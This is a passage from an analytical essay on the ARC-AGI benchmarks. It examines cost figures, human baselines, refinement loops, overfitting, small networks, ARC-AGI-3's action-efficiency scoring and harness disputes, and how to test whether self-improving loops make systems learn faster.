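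In 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times less than o3's $4,500 a year earlier. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes most of this drop to running fewer attempts in parallel, so the drop is weak evidence that models need less computing for the same reasoning. The figures also exclude training costs. The independent developer mvakde objects in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a company can spend any amount on training before the test, until the test puzzles resemble what the model already knows, and still report a low cost per puzzle.

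Human scores depend heavily on who is tested and how their results are combined. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. In a New York University study, the average worker on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, solved 77 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize reports 100 per cent for a panel and 60 per cent for the average person.

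The 100 per cent figure means that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, not that any one person solved them all. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that met this condition. If ten people each have a 60 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is above 99 per cent, so the 60 and 100 per cent figures don't conflict. The 60 per cent figure is uncertain. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that ARC Prize doesn't make clear which puzzles it covers, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that about 75 per cent of those who attempted a given puzzle solved it. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored above both 60 and 75 per cent.

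ARC Prize paid its human testers about $17 per puzzle, mostly because of an attendance fee, and thinks the real cost is closer to $2 to $5. The best models are now more accurate than the average person, and some cost no more. But the testers had no training on the puzzles, while the public doesn't know how many similar puzzles the models were trained on.

### Refinement loops

Some of the progress came from software built around the models. A *refinement loop* proposes a solution to a puzzle, checks it, revises it, and repeats until it passes. This works well on grid puzzles because the worked examples include the answers. A solver can write a program for the diamond puzzle, run it on the two example inputs, and use any wrong cells to work out what to fix.

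Jeremy Berman used an early loop of this kind with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The model wrote many candidate solutions, and his program kept the most promising and had the model produce new candidates from them. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he reports a score of 53.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, at a time when the best language models on their own scored 18 per cent.

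In its review of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) called refinement loops the year's central theme. Its main commercial example is a system built by the start-up Poetiq. The system has a language model write code for a puzzle, runs the code on the worked examples, and returns any errors to the model to fix. With Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the verified ARC-AGI-2 score from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the system later reached 75 per cent with GPT-5.2 for less than $8 per puzzle, but on the public puzzles, which models may have seen in training.

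A loop like Poetiq's improves the system's answer to a puzzle but not its ability to learn. The system starts each puzzle with the same model and procedure, and nothing it found out on earlier puzzles helps it learn the next rule, so it would do no better on the hundredth puzzle than on the first. Adding the loop did make the combined system better at getting a solution out of three examples, but that was a single improvement made by Poetiq's engineers, and it made each puzzle 38 times as expensive.

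Some loops keep information from one puzzle to use on later ones. A system by E. Pang writes solutions in Python and builds a library of reusable program parts to guide its later searches. SOAR, which came second among the papers in ARC Prize's 2025 contest, goes further by training its language model on records of the model's own searches. Like the stored answers in Sunehag's example, a library may save work without making the system learn faster.

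Reasoning models also refine their answers within the chain of thought, often by checking a rule against the examples, rejecting it and trying another. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (pieces of words), while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize expected companies to build refinement into their own products, which would make separate loops less important. In the same month that ARC Prize published Poetiq's score of 54 per cent, GPT-5.2 on its own scored 52.9 per cent at about a sixteenth of the cost.

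It is uncertain how much a refinement loop adds beyond the extra computing it uses. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis compared refining draft programs with using the same number of attempts to write new ones from scratch. On ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, refinement never did better. Trelis used a small model under the contest's limits, and thinks refinement becomes worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands of attempts per puzzle, so Poetiq's larger system may well benefit. But crediting the loop with the whole gain from 31 to 54 per cent would require knowing what Gemini 3 Pro scores without it at $31 per puzzle.

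### Knowledge and overfitting

ARC Prize also claimed in its review of 2025 that the reasoning of current models depends on their knowledge. It argued that models could reliably do a given type of task if their training covered the subject and there was a way to check the answers, but that they reasoned badly about subjects their training didn't cover. It considers human reasoning much less dependent on knowledge, and it listed separating knowledge from reasoning among the problems that still need new ideas.

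ARC Prize also claimed that models were overfitting to its benchmarks. Overfitting usually means that a model memorizes its training examples and then fails on new ones, which a secret test set exposes. ARC Prize described a form that a secret set does not expose. If the public and secret puzzles are very similar, a model trained on a lot of public material can do well on the secret ones without having seen them, but still have trouble with other types of puzzles. ARC Prize believed this was happening with both benchmarks, though it couldn't tell whether developers intended it.

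When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC puzzles are stored as digits, and the usual display shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model had therefore recognized the format and remembered the colour code.

This shows that Gemini 3 had trained on material about ARC, but not how much the training helped. Knowing which colour the digit 3 stands for doesn't make any puzzle easier. A model could learn the colour code from discussions of the public puzzles, which have been online since 2019, without practising on puzzles. ARC Prize acknowledges that it doesn't know how large the effect is.

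Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent, which fitted another of ARC Prize's judgements, that engineering rather than new ideas was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles. But the rise alone doesn't show whether the models had practised on millions of similar puzzles or had become better at reasoning in general. On the same day, GPT-5.6 scored only 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, released three and a half months earlier. That favours the practice explanation, though ARC-AGI-3 uses a different scoring rule.

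ARC Prize's list of scores allows another rough comparison. The o3 preview scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and an estimated 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Two models from 2026 have similar ARC-AGI-1 scores but much higher ones on ARC-AGI-2:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview (December 2024) | 75.7% | about 4% |
| Inkling, from Thinking Machines (July 2026) | 79.5% | 36.5% |
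| Beam 1.0, from Reflection (October 2026) | 74.0% | 23.5% |

If ARC-AGI-2 only required more of the ability that ARC-AGI-1 requires, models with equal scores on ARC-AGI-1 should have about equal scores on ARC-AGI-2, regardless of release date. One explanation for the newer models' higher ARC-AGI-2 scores is that they had trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, which were not public when OpenAI made the o3 preview. Another is that training has since improved the kind of multi-step reasoning that ARC-AGI-2 emphasizes. Developers could settle much of the question by publishing how many grid puzzles they train on.

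*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* used earlier data and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system. It inferred a fundamental limitation in combining rules. Later results don't support this as a general claim, since GPT-6.2 loses less than 3 points between the two benchmarks, though weaker models still lose a lot. The drop the survey found may therefore have reflected how well developers had prepared their models by February 2026 more than a limit on what such models can do.

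mvakde takes the opposite view, that large models are learning to solve ARC puzzles and not to reason abstractly. One of his arguments is that base models, which have not gone through the later stages of training, still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2, so the gains must come from those later stages. That is probably right, but the later stages also teach a model to write out long chains of reasoning, which could help on any puzzle. He infers that developers add many synthetic ARC puzzles at this point, which is plausible but which the scores alone can't prove.

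### Small networks with few priors

Another way to deal with the unknown priors of large models is to start with a network that has hardly any. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a co-author, has 76,000 parameters (learned numbers), while the largest language models have trillions. For each puzzle it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, so any prior knowledge it has is in the design of the network. It searches for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle, a practical counterpart to the shortest programs in Chollet's formula. It solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

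The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and revises its answer up to 16 times. It scores 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize groups it with CompressARC as a method without prior training, but it trains on far more examples than CompressARC does. Ronan McGovern, in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), puts its training at about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each. That is 576 million examples, including repeats, or 100 times as many as a contest entry would have time for. mvakde adds that the model has more than 100 million other parameters not counted in the 7 million, which he likens to a lookup table.

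mvakde's own experiment shows how much a network gains from other puzzles. He trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, for 67 cents. Its training data were public puzzles and the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles, without the test answers. It solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. When he trained it on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does, it solved 20 per cent. More than half of the score therefore depended on what the network had learned from other puzzles of the same type. In Chollet's terms that is a prior, even though this network is tiny and has never seen a sentence of English.

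Designers add their own priors. When mvakde removed the part of the network that encodes each cell's position in the grid, the score fell from 44 to 24 per cent. Many developers also recolour, rotate and reflect the training puzzles, which builds in the assumption that rules usually don't depend on particular colours or directions.

Other developers have since got much higher scores from networks that start from scratch:

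| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| VARC | 60.4% | – |
| Cognizant's transformer | 76% | 17% |

*ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) describes VARC, which treats the grids as pictures and uses a network designed for images. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that trains and answers all the puzzles in a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Like mvakde's network, it trains on the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles but not on the answers.

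These scores should be adjusted downward because most of them come from public puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a predecessor of the Tiny Recursive Model, scored 32 per cent on semi-private puzzles, compared with the 41 per cent its developers had reported on public ones.

Small networks do much of their learning during the test itself. *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a network of 50 million parameters solves 9 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without further training. It solves 47.75 per cent if it first trains on the worked examples of the puzzles it has to solve and the two best of 128 candidate answers are kept. Some of the gain comes from choosing among the candidates rather than from the extra training.

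All the small networks with results on both benchmarks score four to six times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, did better on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 24 per cent on the private puzzles at 20 cents each. But it relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, and the leading contest entries used hundreds of thousands of them. This agrees with ARC Prize's view that a supply of similar puzzles matters a great deal. But the large models differ from the small ones in size as well as in how much they have practised on similar puzzles, so the comparison can't show how much of their lead comes from each.

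Small networks are nevertheless better suited than large ones to measuring learning efficiency, because anyone can list what they were trained on. Cognizant, for example, trained its network to predict the next four cells of the output at once instead of one, and the score rose from about 70 to 76 per cent. If the training puzzles were the same, the network gained more skill from the same experience. People found this improvement, as they did for nearly all the systems on these two benchmarks.

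### Whether models find the intended rule

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. If a puzzle's intended rule is "keep the largest object", a solver that keeps the colour with the most cells will get every answer right until several small objects in a grid share a colour. Chollet's points on a line had the same problem, since a short rule fitted the training points but failed on a new one.

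ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles from computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's research group, helps test for this. It has 16 groups of puzzles, each built around a single concept such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". A solver that has grasped the concept should solve most of the puzzles in its group, while one that relies on accidental features should solve some and fail others. In the first results, published in 2023, people solved about nine in ten of the puzzles, far more than GPT-4 did.

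In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave ConceptARC to reasoning models including o3. They asked for both the output grid and the rule in words, then judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that happened to fit the examples, or wrong. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on shortcuts much more often. Accuracy alone would therefore have overestimated how well the models understood the concepts.

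When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but they still often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it correctly. Their scores therefore underestimated how often they found the rule. The stated rules are imperfect evidence, since a model may not describe the method it actually used. The study also covers only models from 2025, before any had scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

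## Learning efficiency measured in ARC-AGI-3

Everyone who attempts a grid puzzle gets the same few examples, so the score measures how well a solver used them but not how many it needed. ARC-AGI-3 provides no examples. The player gathers its own information by trying things out in a small game, and ARC Prize counts its actions as a proxy for experience in Chollet's sense. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this is the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the series.

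### How the games work

A game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. ARC Prize tells an AI system only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit an action. The player must discover what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

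The designers planned at least six levels per game. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. ARC Prize required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but it allowed more frequent wins on first levels. In the game ls20, for example, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

Like the grid puzzles, the games assume only Core Knowledge. They contain no letters, digits, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". To check whether two games differed enough, the designers compared the length of one program that solves both with the combined length of two programs that each solve one. If the separate programs have 1,000 lines each, and a single 1,000-line program solves both games, the games are too similar. This test is a rough, practical use of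 program length, the quantity behind Chollet's formula.

ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 secret: 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for its contest. In the earlier grid puzzles, the public and secret sets were so alike that practice on the public set helped with the secret one. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the secret games harder than the public ones and gave them largely different rules.

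### From actions to a score

*Action efficiency* is the number of actions a player needs to complete a level, compared with a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A model can reason, run code or reconsider a move as often as it likes at no cost to its score. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a actions, then:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

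With a human baseline of 10 actions, the scores are:

| AI actions | h / a | Squared | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 115% (capped) |

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize trial and error. Without the square, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would still earn half the points. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's online scoring rules both give 115.

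The first row of the table can't occur in an official run. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level, which here means 50 actions. A model that needs 100 actions therefore scores zero on the level, and one that finishes on its fiftieth action scores 4 per cent.

The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A player who matches the baseline on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 75 per cent. A player who never finishes the fifth level can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7 per cent. The total score is the average of the game scores.

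ARC Prize writes that a total of 100 per cent means the AI matched the baseline on every level of every game, but its formula is a little more lenient. If a player earns 115 per cent on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, it needs only 70 per cent on the fifth for a perfect game score. It can earn that 70 per cent with up to 19 per cent more actions than the baseline.

### The human baseline

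When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. On 14 April, according to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median and raised the cap on a level's score from 100 to 115 per cent. The baseline is now the upper median of the players who completed the level, which is the third-best if four or five people finished it. The median rule applies to every result since then, including the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

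Suppose ten people finish a level, the second-best in 20 actions and the sixth-best in 30. An AI system that takes 30 actions would score 44 per cent under the old rule and 100 per cent under the new one.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. In at least one level, a player with no way of knowing better could make an early choice that ruled out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one of the best runs gave luck too much weight. Also, under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100 per cent. The foundation put the net effect of the change at about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

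The first scores were so low that the change in scoring made little difference. According to the website Noqta, ARC Prize first gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.37 per cent, GPT-5.4 0.26, Claude Opus 4.6 0.25 and Grok 4.20 zero. After the rescoring, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent, followed by Gemini with 0.40, GPT-5.4 with 0.20 and Grok with 0.10. More lenient rules should not have lowered GPT-5.4's score, so something else must have changed.

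ARC Prize's claim that humans solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people solved each one, as with the grid puzzles. ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco, who saw each game once and had a soft limit of 20 minutes. In its data for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) succeeded. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35 and two of 12 solved sp80. In those two games, the upper median on the last level comes from the slower of the two finishers, so one person sets the baseline for the level with the most weight.

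momom2, a forum user, calls the headline comparison between 100 per cent for humans and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a metric to produce the result they wanted. The objection is fair as far as the headline goes. Human success is 100 per cent by construction, because the designers dropped or revised games that too few people solved, and the average person scores far lower. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. But the metric didn't create the gap, since models that score under 1 per cent are far below the average tester too.

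momom2 also objects that the metric can't register play that is better than human. That is nearly true. With a baseline of 10, a system that takes nine actions gets the same 115 per cent as one that takes two.

### Results from March to November 2026

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (rescored) |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
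| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Astra's two scores come from the same model in different harnesses. The October and November scores, from ARC Prize's list of results, are so close to Astra's higher score that they probably belong with it rather than with the 62.7 per cent. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed GPT-6.2's result, the first perfect score.

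The earliest scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. Between March and July, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent at a cost of about $10,000. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that the foundation then rewrote its standard instructions to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. It also reports that the foundation did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. But even if the new wording had tripled the launch scores, they would have stayed below 2 per cent.

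Claude Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, four of them at or above human level, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize credits stronger logical reasoning, which it says let the model explore and plan with less help. But a later model's higher score doesn't show what caused the improvement or whether any AI system contributed to it.

Some recent models do well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and almost completely fail at the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. This fits the view that practice on similar puzzles accounts for much of the progress on ARC-AGI-2. But the games also require skills that the puzzles don't, such as choosing what to try next and keeping track of a long history, and smaller models may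 be worse at these for other reasons.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems that could solve a game to need many more actions than people. It now reports that this is true of brute-force search but not of the leading models, which usually play about as efficiently as a person once they have worked out the rules.

### GPT-6 Astra compared with people

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. These figures come from the run that scored 98.6 per cent, at the highest reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness. The run that scored 99.9 per cent used a lower effort setting.

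Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions than the median successful player, or about five for every ten. The score stops rising at about nine actions for every ten, so the total does not reflect most of this advantage. Astra's lead over the average person is even larger, because the baseline excludes people who did not complete the level.

Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers at least $115 per session, or $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game solved. If people solved the secret games as often as the public ones, a solved game would cost about $35 in human pay, a tenth of Astra's cost. Most of that pay is for people's time and willingness to come. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

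Astra kept its notes in a shorthand it made up for the games. In s5i5, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls, and Astra referred to the mechanisms by their colour numbers. The note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan of three changes, in order, to mechanisms 8 and 10. The note "14+=(59,11)" gives the position of the control that lengthens mechanism 14. In another game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the turn, the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it is facing.

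Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation in July, and ARC Prize has seen similar notes from other models, though it found Astra's unusually precise and dense. To be useful, such notes must describe how the game works and omit nearly everything else on the screen. They are therefore good evidence that Astra had found the rules, and stronger evidence than a correct answer grid gives in ARC-AGI-1. They are less conclusive evidence of how Astra chose its moves.

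ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside research team's harness that lets a model write and run code. In tu93, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added one for the rules of combat, one to predict the patrols' movements, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

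### The model or the model plus its harness

 

Before Astra came out, a dispute about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed how much the harness matters. It began on 29 July 2026 with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

OpenAI's researchers blamed the official harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33, so the record could lose the start of a level before the model finished it.

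OpenAI changed two settings, both of which it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. The score was still below OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average human tester.

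According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. By September the foundation had decided to report two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the developer's own way of managing memory, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction.

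ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. Dividing its costs by the 55 games gives these figures:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost per game | Provider Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
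| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |

In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. The harness keeps visible replies but not private reasoning, so Astra probably lost its thinking at low effort but kept it when it had to think in the reply. If so, the Standard scores partly measure how well a model writes notes to itself. In the Provider Adapter harness, more reasoning made the runs cheaper, presumably because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves.

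Most of the difference between the ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra must come from the models. With the Standard harness, the official score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. A more helpful harness added 37 points to Astra's best score, taking it to 99.9 per cent. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that score to the harness, but similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3 per cent, and on the easier public games.

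The contents of a harness matter more than whether a model has one. Retained reasoning and compaction add no information about any game, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Other harnesses contain the answers. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. Another harness, which the organisation describes as containing as much human intelligence as possible, scored 95.3 per cent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

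A harness from Duke University is harder to classify. It lets a model run Python code to search its own history of moves. Its developers built it using three public games, and ARC Prize then ran it on the full public set, including games the developers had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On bp35, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

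ARC Prize takes this as evidence that gains from a harness on known games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the developers had worked with, so the 97.1 per cent score was itself a success on an unfamiliar game. bp35 is also harder, since only two of 14 people solved it, compared with six of 12 for tr87. The result is better evidence that poor access to its own history was the main thing holding Opus 4.6 back in tr87, and that something else held it back in bp35.

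### What an action count leaves out

Action counts include both exploration and execution, but only exploration is learning. Suppose a player who already knows the rules needs 30 actions to finish a level, and the human baseline is 40. A typical person then spends about ten actions finding out the rules. An AI system that takes 50 actions spends 20 on this, twice as many, but still scores 64 per cent. A system can also save actions by planning shorter routes, without learning the rules any sooner. Some of Astra's 51.7 per cent saving may come from shorter routes. ARC Prize has estimated the fewest actions a fully informed player would need, and subtracting that number from every player's count would give a better measure of learning.

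The score does not count thinking between moves. This agrees with Chollet's formula, which counts information and not computation, but it favours machines. A model can compare far more plans before making a move than the few a person can consider in 20 minutes. Learning that scores as efficient may use a lot of computation, as the cost of about $342 per game suggests.

The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One try is enough to show what a key does, and a model that has the rules right can simulate the rest of the level without error. Outside such games, chance often affects the outcome of an experiment, so the experiment has to be repeated, and a system that learns quickly from single observations may do much worse.

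The largest omission is what the model knew before its first move. Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only experience. In an experiment that the company Agno published on the public games, a small model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 37.33 without notes and 96.42 when it started with notes that GPT-5.6 had written after playing. The notes gave the small model information about the games but didn't make it a better learner, and the action count alone can't distinguish prior information from better learning. Agno sells software for AI agents and has an interest in such results, but this reasoning doesn't depend on the exact scores.

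Developers could put similar knowledge into a model by training it on thousands of generated games in the ARC-AGI-3 style. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. It can check a harness, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The secret games' unfamiliar rules give some protection, because practice on other games would teach general habits, such as testing each key once, more than their solutions. Chollet left open whether such habits count as knowledge or as a better way of learning.

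### Whether Astra met the standard

In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defined in advance what counts as beating the benchmark. An AI system has to match or exceed human action efficiency on games it sees for the first time, averaged across all the private games. Astra did this on the 55 semi-private games, by a wide margin when actions are counted directly. There is therefore a strong case that it met the criterion as stated, with two reservations. ARC Prize's results for Astra don't cover the 55 games reserved for the contest, and Astra passed only with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

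ARC Prize nevertheless declines to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this. Its reason is that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

This is consistent with the definition, because "any skill" covers far more than short games on a grid. Failing at tasks that ordinary people can do is good evidence that a system lacks general learning ability, but succeeding at them is much weaker evidence that the system has it. In April 2026, ARC Prize presented its human data as the "receipt" for its claim that AGI did not yet exist. After September, it could no longer use the data this way and had to rely on skills that the benchmark doesn't test.

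GPT-6.2's reception gives that position some support. TecStudio reports that the model with the perfect score got 62 points on a general index of AI ability, three fewer than Claude Fable 5.2, and tied with GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding agents. Users complained that it repeated steps in loops and interrupted long tasks with odd questions. The scores and complaints concern skill and convenience, so they don't contradict the ARC-AGI-3 result, but they suggest that learning a small game quickly is different from doing long jobs well.

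Several models score between 97 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the scores can no longer separate the leading systems, though the raw action counts still could. ARC Prize is now working on the next benchmarks and wants them to address, among other questions, how to evaluate recursive self-improvement.

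## How to test whether a loop makes a system learn faster

As of mid-October 2026, ARC Prize does not seem to have published a design for its planned test of recursive self-improvement or for an ARC-AGI-4. But Chollet's definition implies what such a test should measure, and other researchers have worked out many of the controls it would need.

### The criterion

A self-improving loop makes a system learn faster if later generations reach a fixed level of skill on unfamiliar tasks with less experience than earlier generations needed, and the loop's changes are the cause.

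Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the average number of attempts that generations 1, 2 and 3 need to reach the skill threshold θ on the same unfamiliar tasks. A loop meets the criterion if n₁ > n₂ > n₃ by more than chance would produce, and if the loop caused the fall rather than something else, such as engineers' work on the system. The criterion does not require the improver itself to get better, which is a stronger claim and needs a separate comparison.

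A single ARC-AGI score cannot meet this criterion, however high it is. Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 describes one model at one time, so it gives one value of n and no trend. There is no trend across the 55 games either, because Astra carries nothing it works out from one game to the next. People also chose the model's design and training data, so a good score may be due to their choices.

Comparing successive models comes closer to testing whether a loop makes a system learn faster. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness, which suggests that n is falling. But OpenAI may have used more computing power, had better ideas, trained on similar games or relied more on AI agents, and any mixture of these could explain the scores.

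### What the formula implies over generations

Chollet's score is roughly skill times generalization difficulty (GD), divided by priors (P) plus experience (E). In a loop, whatever one generation leaves behind is part of the next one's starting state. If that includes solutions to similar tasks, P rises and GD falls. In this invented example, a loop stores more solutions to one kind of puzzle with every generation:

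| Generation | Skill | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

Skill rises by more than half, but the score falls by about 80 per cent. As with system B and its board game, the low score is not evidence that generation 3 learns badly.

On a task that has nothing in common with the stored solutions, P stays at 0.2 and GD at 0.5, so only E can change. Suppose generation 1 must see each relevant fact twice to retain it, which makes E 0.6, and generation 3 must see it only once, which makes E 0.3. At equal skill, the fraction rises from 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.63, to 0.5 / 0.5, or 1.0, which is the kind of increase a loop that meets the criterion would produce.

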